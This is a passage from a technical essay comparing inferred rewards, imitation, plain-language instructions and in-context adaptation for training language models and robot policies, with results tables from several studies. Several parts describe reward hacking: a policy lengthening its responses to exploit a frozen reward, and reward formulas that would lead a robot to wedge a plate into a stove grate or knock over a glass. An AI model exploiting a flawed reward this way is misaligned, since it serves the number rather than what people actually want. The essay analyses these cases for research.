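| Imitation, then DPO | 82.0 | – |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone | 72.4 | – |
| Imitation, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8 | – |

With 4,000 demonstrations, imitation did better than the inferred reward, and using both in sequence did best. With 500 demonstrations, the inferred reward did better than imitation, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. One would expect this reversal if a simple reward needs fewer examples than a policy.

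The other rows help show where the gain came from. Training the imitated policy on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered its win rate from 79.0 to 73.8 percent. This training also used the model's own outputs, so using them was not enough to produce the gain, and the choice of reward mattered. DPO, which used no separate reward model and learned to prefer the demonstrations to saved responses from the policy, reached 82.0 percent. Contrasting good responses with the model's own may therefore account for part of the gain. The intervals for DPO and PARED also overlap.

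PARED also used information that imitation lacked. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, nine times as many as the model being trained. Without prior imitation, those scores alone did as well as the inferred reward. The ranking of the methods also varied with the model and the prompts. With a small Gemma model instead of Qwen, imitation followed by the inferred reward won 61.8 percent of comparisons, while imitation followed by the plain scores won 75.9 percent. With Qwen on another set of prompts, the inferred reward did better without imitation first (71.7 percent) than with it (66.6 percent).

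### A reward that has to keep changing

A reward meant to transfer to another environment must remain useful without updates. Wiliński and colleagues tested a version of this requirement by fitting the reward once, before reinforcement learning, and then freezing it. The win rates are again for 4,000 demonstrations.

| Features | Starting point | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
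| all eight | original model | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| all eight | after imitation | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| without length | original model | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| without length | after imitation | 83.7 | 84.6 |

After imitation, freezing the full reward instead of refitting it cut the win rate from 85.8 to 58.1 percent, well below imitation alone. The frozen classifier gave length a positive weight, so it tended to rate longer responses as more like demonstrations. The policy overoptimized this reward by lengthening its responses from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Refitting kept the average near 648. By the end of training, the frozen reward usually scored the policy's responses above the demonstrations.

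A reward that needs constant refitting resembles the discriminator in GAIL, which guides training but can't be reliably reused afterward. But the seven-feature reward worked almost as well frozen as it did with refitting. Training on it without imitation reached 83.2 percent, compared with 79.0 for imitation alone, a result that the eight-feature experiments would not have suggested. In this case, the designers found a compact, reusable reward by removing a misleading feature, much as Fu and colleagues obtained a transferable reward by excluding the action.

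However, the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and the two audiences didn't change. The experiment therefore tests whether a fixed reward remains useful when a policy is optimized against it, which reuse requires, but not whether the reward transfers to a new environment. The researchers also used a fitted reward without training on it, to pick the best of 16 responses from a different model. The response it picked beat a random alternative in 58.2 percent of comparisons, a modest benefit.

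### Practice on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model even when its imitation data already contain everything it needs to know. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a task called parity, in which the model sees a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give their product. Most training examples show only the answer, but some also show the numbers being multiplied one by one. The step-by-step examples are easy to learn from, whereas learning to give the product of 50 numbers in a single step is practically impossible.

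A quarter of the model's training examples included step-by-step solutions. After millions of examples, the model still did no better than random guessing when it always chose the most probable next token. After a switch to reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, accuracy rose almost immediately to 100 percent and the answers became longer.

When the model samples its answers, a quarter are long and correct. The rest are short guesses, half of which are correct by luck. Out of 100 samples, 25 long answers and 37.5 short ones therefore earn the reward on average. Training only on these raises the share of long answers from 25 to 40 percent, and each further round doubles the odds of a long answer. Imitation alone succeeds once long solutions make up more than about a third of the data, so one round is enough.

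The reward adds very little information here, only a yes or no per attempt, and the policy learns how to solve the task from the demonstrations. Practice matters because it produces attempts for the reward to select from. Selecting the right demonstrations beforehand would have made reinforcement learning unnecessary, since imitation learned the task perfectly when three quarters of the examples had long solutions.

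### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorize?

The best-known evidence that reward training generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the rules each time. Both kinds of training started from a model that had already had some SFT.

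The table gives performance under the changed rules, as the percentage of games solved or of navigation steps chosen correctly.

| Task | Before | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

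Supervised fine-tuning left the model almost unable to navigate under the new rules, while reinforcement learning improved its navigation. In the card game, reinforcement learning improved performance by only 3 to 3.5 points.

Unlike most of the evidence from language models, these results concern changed conditions, but they don't show a reward transferring. The reward was a program that checks answers, and the researchers used it only under the old rules, with no re-optimization after the change. It was a policy that generalized, and the experiment compares two ways of training one.

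Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. They also built a fake version of the test in which the prompt announced the new names but the game accepted only the old ones. In Sokoban, the fine-tuned models succeeded in the fake version about as often as on the original task, so they could still solve the puzzle but did not follow the instructions, which had never varied in training.

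When Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in each training example and listed those names in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning generalized well to new names. This fits the coverage explanation from robotics, because the names now varied between demonstrations and the prompt showed which ones applied.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suggest that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning because it trains on more data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning, which generates eight attempts per problem, raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did less well, but it came close when given as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced,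 about 39,000. Adding 98,000 incorrect solutions brought it level with reinforcement learning, perhaps because many of the steps in those solutions are right. Fine-tuning on the best mixture of solutions, 90 percent from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10 percent from the larger Qwen3-14B, did better than reinforcement learning.

Some of the original gap may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten answer options per question, the model scored 45.7 after reinforcement learning and 1.1 after fine-tuning on solutions generated by Qwen3-14B, one per problem. Random guessing would score about 10, so the fine-tuned model probably gave many answers in a format the grading program couldn't read.

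Both replies show that the supervised objective doesn't prevent generalization, but they leave open whether developers can do without rewards, because rewards helped produce the best data. Most of the data in Hou and colleagues' best mixture came from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues first trained a Qwen3-8B model by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, then took their worked solutions from it, keeping only the correct ones. Imitation can pass on much of the benefit of a reward once developers have used it to produce and select good solutions.

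### From easy problems to hard ones

Lin and colleagues also tested harder problems than those in the demonstrations. Their Sokoban models trained on 6-by-6 grids with one box and were tested on 10-by-10 grids, two boxes, or both. The card game tests used larger numbers or a fifth card. Models trained only on answers did much worse on these problems. Training on written reasoning helped considerably, and combining it with varied prompts matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on these benchmarks.

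The rule that every box must stand on a target applies unchanged to a grid of any size, which is an advantage of the reward that the comparison of policies doesn't capture. The search program that produced the bare answers for the small grids could use the same rule on larger ones, though it would need more computation. For puzzles like this, the reward extends exactly from easy problems to hard ones, while the policy extends only as far as it has learned a general method.

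That advantage depends on having an exact rule for checking answers. A learned reward model might judge answers to hard problems less accurately, just as a policy solves hard problems less often. If judging is simpler than solving, the reward model's accuracy should fall more slowly than the policy's as problems get harder. Developers could then use the reward model to train policies on problems for which nobody has demonstrated a solution. Lin and colleagues' experiments can't test this, because a program checked every answer.

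### Reward training for robots

Robots offer a more direct test, because disturbances can change what an action does. Two different methods are called *RobustVLA*. Guo and colleagues' method improves a VLA through imitation. *RobustVLA: Robustness-Aware Reinforcement Post-Training* (Hongyin Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing the task. It also penalizes large policy changes between updates and actions that react too strongly to small changes in the image. The robot trains with noise in its images and actions.

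The researchers compared this method on the LIBERO household tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the policies trained only by imitation, and RIPT-VLA, which trains on the success reward without the penalties. The table gives average success rates in percent. "Both" combines rotated images with mild noise in the actions.

| Disturbance | Imitation (OpenVLA-OFT) | Success reward (RIPT-VLA) | Success reward with penalties and noise |
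|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 80.6 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Actions only | 53.5 | 50.5 | 54.8 |
| Both | 69.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

A variant that increased the noise gradually reached 82.1 percent under both disturbances.

With only one kind of disturbance, training on the success reward did about as well as imitation or slightly worse. With both kinds, it raised the success rate by almost 9 points, and nearly all of that gain came from the group of tasks with many steps. The success rate in that group rose from 40.8 to 72.2 percent, while in the other three groups it rose by 2 points or less. Mistakes have more time to accumulate in long tasks, so this pattern looks more like a benefit of practice than better adaptation to the disturbance.

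In another experiment, the researchers came close to the re-optimization that the reward-transfer argument recommends. They continued training a pretrained policy under rotated images and stronger action noise, with the same success reward. RIPT-VLA got worse with more practice. With the penalties, a small amount of practice raised success by 8 points for opening a drawer and by 16 points for putting away a bowl. The reward was correct in both cases, because tilting the camera doesn't change what counts as success. The results differed in whether the learning algorithm could turn that reward into a good policy. The argument's fourth premise is that it can, but a correct reward does not guarantee this.

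## Instructions in ordinary language compared with reward functions

People usually give each other tasks in ordinary language rather than as reward functions, and a VLA also receives its task as a sentence, such as "move the plate". Like a reward function, an instruction specifies what someone wants and leaves the movements open, which is what made rewards attractive to Ng and Russell. It is therefore another way to describe the task, and their criteria (succinct, robust, transferable) apply to it too.

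### One task in two forms

Robot benchmarks already contain both forms. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, define a task as a triple

T = (l, e, G)

where l is the instruction, e is the environment, and G is a test that returns 1 if the current state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. The policy receives l but not G. Its score is the probability that G returns 1 before time runs out.

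Take the task "put the plate on the stove". The instruction has six words. As a reward function, an engineer might write:

- 1 when the plate's center is within 8 cm of the burner's center, its base is less than 1 cm above the cooktop, and the gripper is open
- −0.01 for every time step
- −c if the plate breaks

The reward needs sensors or software to measure these distances and detect a broken plate, and an optimizer that can plan or practice. The instruction needs an interpreter with knowledge of plates, stoves and what people usually want when they say such things. The instruction can be short only because the interpreter supplies the missing details, which takes billions of parameters in a VLA such as π0.7.

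Neither the instruction nor the reward mentions the glass next to the plate. A person who hears the instruction will try not to knock it over. The reward assigns no value to the glass, so a robot that maximizes the reward will knock it over if that saves a step. The engineer can add a term for the glass, but a kitchen contains many other things that would also need values. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* quotes Littman and colleagues on how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

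The instruction also doesn't specify which plate and which burner to use, or what to do if the burner is on. An interpreter can guess from the situation or ask, but whoever writes the reward function has to settle these questions beforehand.

### A different stove

In another kitchen, the robot faces a gas stove whose metal grates hold a plate 4 cm above the cooktop. The instruction still applies unchanged, but the reward function doesn't, because a correctly placed plate fails its height test. The robot would keep losing 0.01 per step while it tried to lower the plate, and if the plate fits between the grates, wedging it there would earn the most reward. The engineer could instead test whether some part of the stove supports the plate. This is easy in a simulator, but in a real kitchen a vision network has to judge it, and its training images may not have included this stove.

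This failure is consistent with the second premise of the reward-transfer argument, that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. The owner still wants the same thing, but the formula described it using a detail of the old stove. The instruction leaves such details to the interpreter, so it transfers well only if the interpreter knows enough about stoves.

The comparison changes if the kitchen stays the same but the robot gets a heavier arm. The instruction and the reward function both still describe the task, but neither specifies the new movements. The robot can learn them by practicing with the reward function, which scores every attempt. It can't learn this way from the instruction alone unless a person or program judges whether each attempt satisfied it. Without practice, the robot depends on a policy that can already control the heavier arm.

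### Trade-offs and degrees of success

Rewards handle trade-offs exactly, provided someone supplies the numbers. Suppose that carrying the plate quickly takes 20 steps and breaks it 5 percent of the time, while carrying it slowly takes 40 steps and breaks it 1 percent of the time. A broken plate earns no point for delivery. The expected totals are

fast: 0.95 − 0.05c − 0.20 = 0.75 − 0.05c

slow: 0.99 − 0.01c − 0.40 = 0.59 − 0.01c

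The robot should go slowly if c is more than 4, that is, if breaking a plate outweighs four deliveries. Adding "carefully" to the instruction also pushes the robot toward going slowly, without anyone choosing c. That is probably enough for one plate in one kitchen, but it doesn't determine whether a restaurant that moves thousands of plates a day should take twice as long to halve the breakage.

The test G is binary, so it returns 0 both for a plate on the counter beside the stove and for a plate in pieces on the floor. A plain statement of a goal doesn't rank failures either. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the task of reaching the goal as fast as possible doesn't determine whether standing still is better than walking into the fire. A full reward function ranks every outcome, but the ranking may be wrong for outcomes its author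 never thought about.

### Tasks that rewards cannot express

Some tasks are easy to state in words, but no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express them. One example is a town's rule that drivers may keep to either side of the road but not switch. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives a similar example on a grid, where the agent may choose any of four directions but must then always move that way. If the state is only the agent's position, no such reward makes exactly those four policies optimal.

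Such tasks, which no reward can express, turned up in nearly every type of small environment tested in the same paper. The experiments drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each type, and the share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

One of its theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. The first premise of the reward-transfer argument, that a compact reward explains the behavior, can then hold in every environment while the second premise fails. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds one reward for a given finite list of environments, if such a reward exists, but the designer needs to know the list.

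The usual reply is to enlarge the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines two kinds of counterexample. In the first, someone prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The paper's axioms exclude this preference because the two policies produce identical experience. For the second kind, which includes the drivers, the paper cites later work by Abel and colleagues that resolves the counterexample by constructing new states in a simple way. On the grid, the state could include the agent's first direction. A reward of 1 for every move in that direction then makes only the four intended policies optimal.

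This works, but it makes the state space five times as large, because each state must also record which of the four directions the agent moved in first, or that it hasn't moved yet. If a task depends on more of the past, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. An observer who infers a reward from behavior also has to work out which part of the past matters.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a reward can express a given ranking of policies. It covers tasks with several objectives, tasks with risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. "Never block your own way to the stove's off switch" is an example of a modal task. In one kitchen, an engineer could penalize every position from which the robot can't reach the switch. But those positions depend on the transition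 law, so the engineer would have to make a new list for each new kitchen. The instruction can be reused without changes, which makes it the more transferable description for modal tasks.

### Do robot policies follow the words?

An instruction that applies in every kitchen is useful only if the policy follows it. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions in LIBERO-Plus lowered success by only 25 points on average, the second-smallest loss among their seven perturbations. They then removed the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite of tasks that vary the object, and much worse only on the suite of long tasks. They also changed the target object in the instructions, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

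LIBERO's design explains much of this. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that in three of LIBERO's four suites, the scene layout alone usually identifies the task. A policy can therefore fit those demonstrations without using the instruction. The fourth suite, LIBERO-Goal, has ten tasks in one kitchen, so the policy needs the instruction to tell them apart.

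*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier studies that found opposite results in the two kinds of suite. In LIBERO-Goal, when the instruction named a different task from the same kitchen, OpenVLA-OFT completed that task in 97 percent of runs. In the suite that varies the object, when the instruction named a different object, four other policies still aimed for the original one in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials. The two studies tested different policies, but the pattern fits the coverage explanation that policies learned to use the words where the training data required it.

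### Familiar movements under new instructions

In the LIBERO-Goal test, the policy had already practiced the newly named task. "Put the plate on the stove" would be harder, because the suite has demonstrations of putting a bowl on the stove and of pushing the plate to the front of the stove, but none of putting the plate on the stove.

Zhou and colleagues designed LIBERO-PRO to test such changes. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup although the instruction still named the dressing. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the spot where the bottle had been. When the instruction was "xxx", it made nearly the same movements as with the real instruction. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when instructed to do one and then the other.

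*Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) quotes LIBERO-PRO's official scores on changed tasks for five models, which range from 0 to 6.8 percent. These scores are probably too low, because Chen, Hou and colleagues found that the benchmark's released code gave policies the original instruction even when the task had changed. With the correct instruction, π0.5 succeeded on 11 percent of the changed tasks in the object suite. Yang and colleagues' own model reached 20.4 percent across all suites. In one run it put a wine bottle on the stove, as the new instruction specified, although it had learned in training to use the rack in that scene. It must have received the new instruction, which may account for part of its lead.

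The corrected results are still poor. For both π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, success on changed tasks and with swapped objects was at least 42 points below normal in every suite. Chen, Hou and colleagues labeled 381 runs of π0.5 under altered instructions or scenes to see what the robot did instead. It repeated the original task in 52 percent of runs and performed another practiced task in 15 percent. Including mixtures of practiced tasks, the robot followed familiar behavior in 69 percent of runs, followed the changed requirement at least approximately in 27 percent, and behaved incoherently in 4 percent. For example, when told to put a plate on the cabinet, the policy could neatly put the bowl there, as in its demonstrations.

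The wording of an instruction affects the policy mainly by selecting one of the behaviors it learned in training. Vision then guides the movement. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they also swapped two objects, in all nine trials the arm followed whichever object now stood in the familiar place.

An experiment supports this account. π0.5's action network takes an internal representation as input. During a run, the researchers replaced that representation with one computed from another task's instruction and first image. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 control runs. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement also removed its live view of the scene.

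The carrot and banana failures that Tsagkas and colleagues found show the same split. Both π0.5 and OTTER chose the right object but usually made the movement they had been trained to perform on it.

### Extra words and missing words

In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues kept the original instruction and added one to three irrelevant clauses. A single clause reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5 percent of its normal success rate and AVA-VLA to 1.6 percent. The other five models kept about 60 to 73 percent of theirs. As with the benchmark's other mild perturbations, the added clauses may not have caused all of the loss in these five models.

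OpenVLA-OFT apparently responds to the form of the text more than to its meaning. The same kind of model succeeded on LIBERO-Plus's object suite without any instruction, but one irrelevant clause nearly always made it fail. That failure would be unlikely if the model ignored language.

Jang and colleagues gave six policies an empty instruction in LIBERO-Goal's kitchen. All six started moving in every run, and five completed some task in 30.5 to 94 percent of runs. Two versions of GR00T did choose the right task when the instruction named one, but they still completed a task in 61 to 73 percent of runs when the instruction described an impossible action. Putting "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction stopped none of the six.

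The training data also explain this, since every demonstration shows a robot carrying out a task, and none shows one correctly keeping still. A reward function would have an advantage here, because if it slightly penalizes every movement, staying still is optimal when no task is active, and nobody has to demonstrate it. Jang and colleagues instead fine-tuned GR00T on data in which 15 percent of the instructions were empty or meaningless and the correct response was to hold still. After that, the policy never completed a task when given such instructions, although the arm sometimes drifted. The policy still started moving when the instruction was impossible.

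Yang and colleagues did better by also training their model to write a short description of the scene and a verdict on whether the instruction fits it. The verdict blocked 166 of the 180 runs in which the instruction named objects missing from the scene, and none of the 20 runs in which the instruction was feasible.

Better data also help policies use the instruction and the scene together. Chen, Hou and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in visibly different scenes, and trained on matching pairs. On a real UR5e arm, with 400 demonstrations in either case, successes with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts. The method is still imitation and uses no reward.

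Most of these failures come from policies fine-tuned on a few dozen simulated tasks. π0.7, whose training was far broader, followed most instructions in kitchens it had never seen. The failures show that a policy can accept many more instructions than it can follow, so an instruction that people understand perfectly may not work on a robot.

### Language models that write reward programs

A language model can also translate a task into a reward function and let an optimizer find the movements. Eureka (2023) was an early success of this approach. A language model wrote reward programs, reinforcement learning trained a policy on each, and the model revised the programs based on how well the policies did. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues point out in *GRACE* (2026) that Eureka needs the true reward to measure how well a policy did, so it can't be used when the true reward is unavailable.

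GRACE infers the program from demonstrations instead, which makes it a form of IRL. A language model takes states from an expert's runs and from random runs, and writes several Python functions meant to score the expert's states higher. Over many rounds, a search selects functions, favoring the better ones, has the language model revise them using states they score badly, and keeps the best results. GRACE measures quality with the discriminator objective from AIRL. The program's input is the state without the action, the restriction that made AIRL's rewards transfer. GRACE then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on the best program and, if necessary, adds the policy's runs as new negative examples.

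In BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms, doors and objects, eight expert runs per task were enough to produce programs that perfectly separated expert states from other states on new data. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of policies trained on different rewards.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 expert runs | GRACE, 8 expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100 | 37 | 100 |
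| Pick up an object by location | 21 | 0 | 26 |
| Place an object between others (new) | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 79 | 20 | 35 |
| Many tasks together | 95 | 31 | 92 |

Sapora and colleagues invented the tasks marked "new" so that the language model could not have seen them in training. On the matching-door task, GRACE's policy succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward, even though its reward program had classified the recorded states perfectly, so a reward can fit all the recorded data and still be poor to optimize. On simulated bodies, GRACE nearly matched the true reward for a four-legged ant but did worse than GAIL for a humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers that a language model has trouble reading. Sapora and colleagues also trained policies for three tasks in a phone's clock app. None of these experiments changed the transition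 law between inferring the reward and using it, so they don't test transfer in Russell's sense.

In both Eureka and GRACE, an optimizer still maximizes a number, so neither shows that instructions replace rewards. Eureka uses language to write the reward. In GRACE's experiment with many BabyAI tasks, the instruction selects the reward, but a single program defines how to measure it. That program takes the state and a goal in words and returns a score, much like the test G in a benchmark.

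A VLA interprets the sentence while it acts, so people can check the interpretation only by watching the robot. A reward program contains the interpretation in a form that people can read and correct before training starts. An engineer who read the program for the plate could notice the 1 cm height limit and ask what would happen on a gas stove. However, the robot, or a simulation of it, then has to practice in the new kitchen, while a VLA that interprets the sentence correctly can start at once.

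## Adapting in context instead of re-optimizing a reward

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen could also find the right movements by trial and error while its weights stay fixed. This is in-context adaptation, where behavior changes because the model's input includes what has happened so far. Re-optimization uses the same kind of experience to train a new policy. If a pretrained policy can improve in context, the fifth premise of the reward-transfer argument, that a copied policy does not adapt, can be false even when the policy's initial input doesn't show what has changed.

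### Copying a learner instead of an expert

Recordings of experts are a poor source for this ability. Suppose the walker at the river can see whether the bridge is standing, but the policy cloned from the walker's trips can't. The walker never tries to cross when the bridge is out, so the recordings contain no failed attempts. Giving the clone a memory doesn't help much. In the recordings, the walker heads for the bridge only after seeing that it is standing, so if the clone happens to set off that way, it will treat its own steps as evidence that it should keep going, even if the bridge is out.

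Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, avoided this by copying agents that were still learning. Their method has three steps:

1. Train many separate reinforcement learning agents, each on its own task, and save every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones.
2. Train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from a history that spans several episodes.
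3. Freeze the weights, put the network in a new task with an empty history, and add each new observation, action and reward to its input.

The training objective is to maximize the average of

log π(aₜ | history, oₜ)

where oₜ is the current observation. This is behavioral cloning with a learning algorithm as the demonstrator. Actions late in a history are better than early ones, so a network can predict them accurately only if it works out from the history how the agent would have improved. The history has to cover several episodes, because a single one is usually too short to show any learning.

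One of their test environments, Dark Room, is a 9 by 9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent starts in the middle, observes its own position and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. An episode lasts 20 steps and no square is more than 8 steps from the middle, so there is always enough time to reach a goal whose location is known. Otherwise the agent has to search, and only the reward shows that it has found the goal. After that, the history contains the goal's location, and the best continuation is to go straight there.

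Laskin and colleagues also ran tests on a slot machine with ten arms. The arms that paid well were odd-numbered 95 percent of the time in training and even-numbered 95 percent of the time in the test. The distilled network still learned which arms paid well. A network trained the same way, but only on expert recordings, did poorly on both versions, as the bridge example would suggest.

The distilled network also learned from less experience than the algorithm it copied. One likely reason is that the training histories can leave out episodes, so the recorded agent appears to improve faster than it did.

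### Predicting the best action from experience

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to record a learner. For each training example of their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), they draw a task, a set D of past interactions in that task, which can come from random behavior, and a state s. The network learns to use D to predict the optimal action in s. When it runs in a new task, D starts empty and grows after each episode.

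Such a network can explore even though it was trained only to predict optimal actions. Suppose each task has four boxes, one of which contains a prize. When D is empty, each box is the right answer in a quarter of the training examples, so the network gives each a probability of 1/4. If D shows that the first box has no prize, the probability becomes 0 for that box and 1/3 for each of the others. An agent that samples its actions from these predictions will therefore only open boxes that could still contain the prize.

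In general, the ideal prediction is

π(a | s, D) = Σ p(c | D) π*(a | s, c)

where c is the environment and π* its optimal policy. This resembles the blend that a clone learns when its input leaves out what differed between environments, but now the weights p(c | D) change as evidence comes in. Sampling from this prediction amounts to drawing an environment that fits the evidence so far and acting optimally in it, a long-known method that statisticians call posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling under certain conditions.

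In the river example, suppose training included as many flooded environments as dry ones, and the agent starts toward the bridge. It takes one step to the near end, then tries to cross and stays in place. This happens only where there was a flood, so the prediction switches to the detour. If the agent has to walk back to the start before taking the 7-step detour, the trip takes 10 steps and earns 10 − 10 = 0. Every later trip earns 3, the same as with re-optimization, as long as the failed step stays in the input.

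On five-armed bandit problems, DPT explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms. In simple decision processes, it also handled goals and transition rules that were absent from its training data, the case Russell had in mind when he argued for rewards. But those environments were small, and the tasks varied in ways the training had covered.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) describes this kind of training in a common framework, where one algorithm produces the interactions in the context and another supplies the actions to imitate. The framework assumes that all the environments share the same states, actions and possible rewards, which may not hold when a policy is moved from one robot body to another.

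These methods train with supervised learning alone, but they still depend on rewards. DPT's labels come from an optimal policy for each training task, which somebody has to compute from that task's reward. Both methods also take rewards as input at test time. If an engineer's formula gives the highest reward for wedging a plate between the grates of a gas stove, an in-context learner will end up wedging the plate too.

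### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning, with only sparse rewards as a guide. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The scores depend on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives the scores, in percent, by the model's reasoning setting.

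| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The weights were the same throughout, so the difference comes from what stayed in the model's input. The amount of effort hardly mattered when the reasoning was preserved, and the lowest of those scores was still 34 points higher than the model's score at maximum effort without the reasoning.

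At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used 51.7 percent fewer per level. Solving the games by trying everything would have taken many more actions. ARC Prize found that once a model had the mechanics right, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI.

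The notes show part of how GPT-6 Astra did this. It wrote down objects, coordinates and rules in its own compact notation, along with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to the game's mechanisms in order.

In a separate test, a third harness called PRO-LONG let the model run code, and the model wrote board parsers, search algorithms and planners for each game. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. This is planning with a learned transition law, written in readable code. The scores in the table come from the other two harnesses, so they don't depend on these programs.

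The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so a single observation can establish a rule. A robot's transition law is much harder to learn because the same command can have slightly different effects each time. GPT-6 Astra is also a poor test of imitation alone, since developers train their most capable models on rewards as well.

### Language models controlling robots

Language models have recently begun to control robots the same way, by recording their attempts and revising their approach. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested twelve models on systems ranging from a pendulum to a humanoid. The models could set forces or motions directly, write a controller in Python, train a policy by reinforcement learning, or give commands to a pretrained policy.

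On simple control problems, the newer Claude models gained most on repeated attempts. On balancing a pendulum and on TwinFlipper, a pinball-like task that no model had seen before, first attempts were about equally good across most generations. Later models then improved much more from one attempt to the next. (Claude Mythos Preview was an exception, with some strong first attempts on the pendulum.)

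These problems also allow a rough comparison with re-optimization. In one version, the language model wrote a reward function, chose a network and trained it for up to an hour and a half. Nearly all models did worse this way than when they wrote and revised a Python controller, although GPT-5.4 did better with training on TwinFlipper. Berman and colleagues point out that a model that trains a network has to define the environment and the reward, and has fewer chances to iterate. The comparison therefore shows that re-optimization is hard to set up, which is relevant to the fourth premise, that one can compute a good policy from the reward in the new environment.

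Repetition did not help on every task. Two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot resemble Russell's case. In one, invisible walls block the direct way to a visible goal, much as the flood blocks the bridge. In the other, the effects of the robot's commands drift further and further from normal. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15 percent on the invisible-wall task, while the newer Opus 4.7 scored 3 percent. A camera view from behind the robot helped on both tasks, so part of the difficulty was probably keeping track of where the robot was.

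In a third task, the models had to plan a whole route through a hallway from a map, without a camera. Practice runs helped every model, and Mythos Preview did well after one. On a harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence and were not yet general planners.

They also removed most of the interaction history while models controlled a robot arm, keeping only the first ten turns and the last six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. On that task, most of the adaptation depended on the last few steps.

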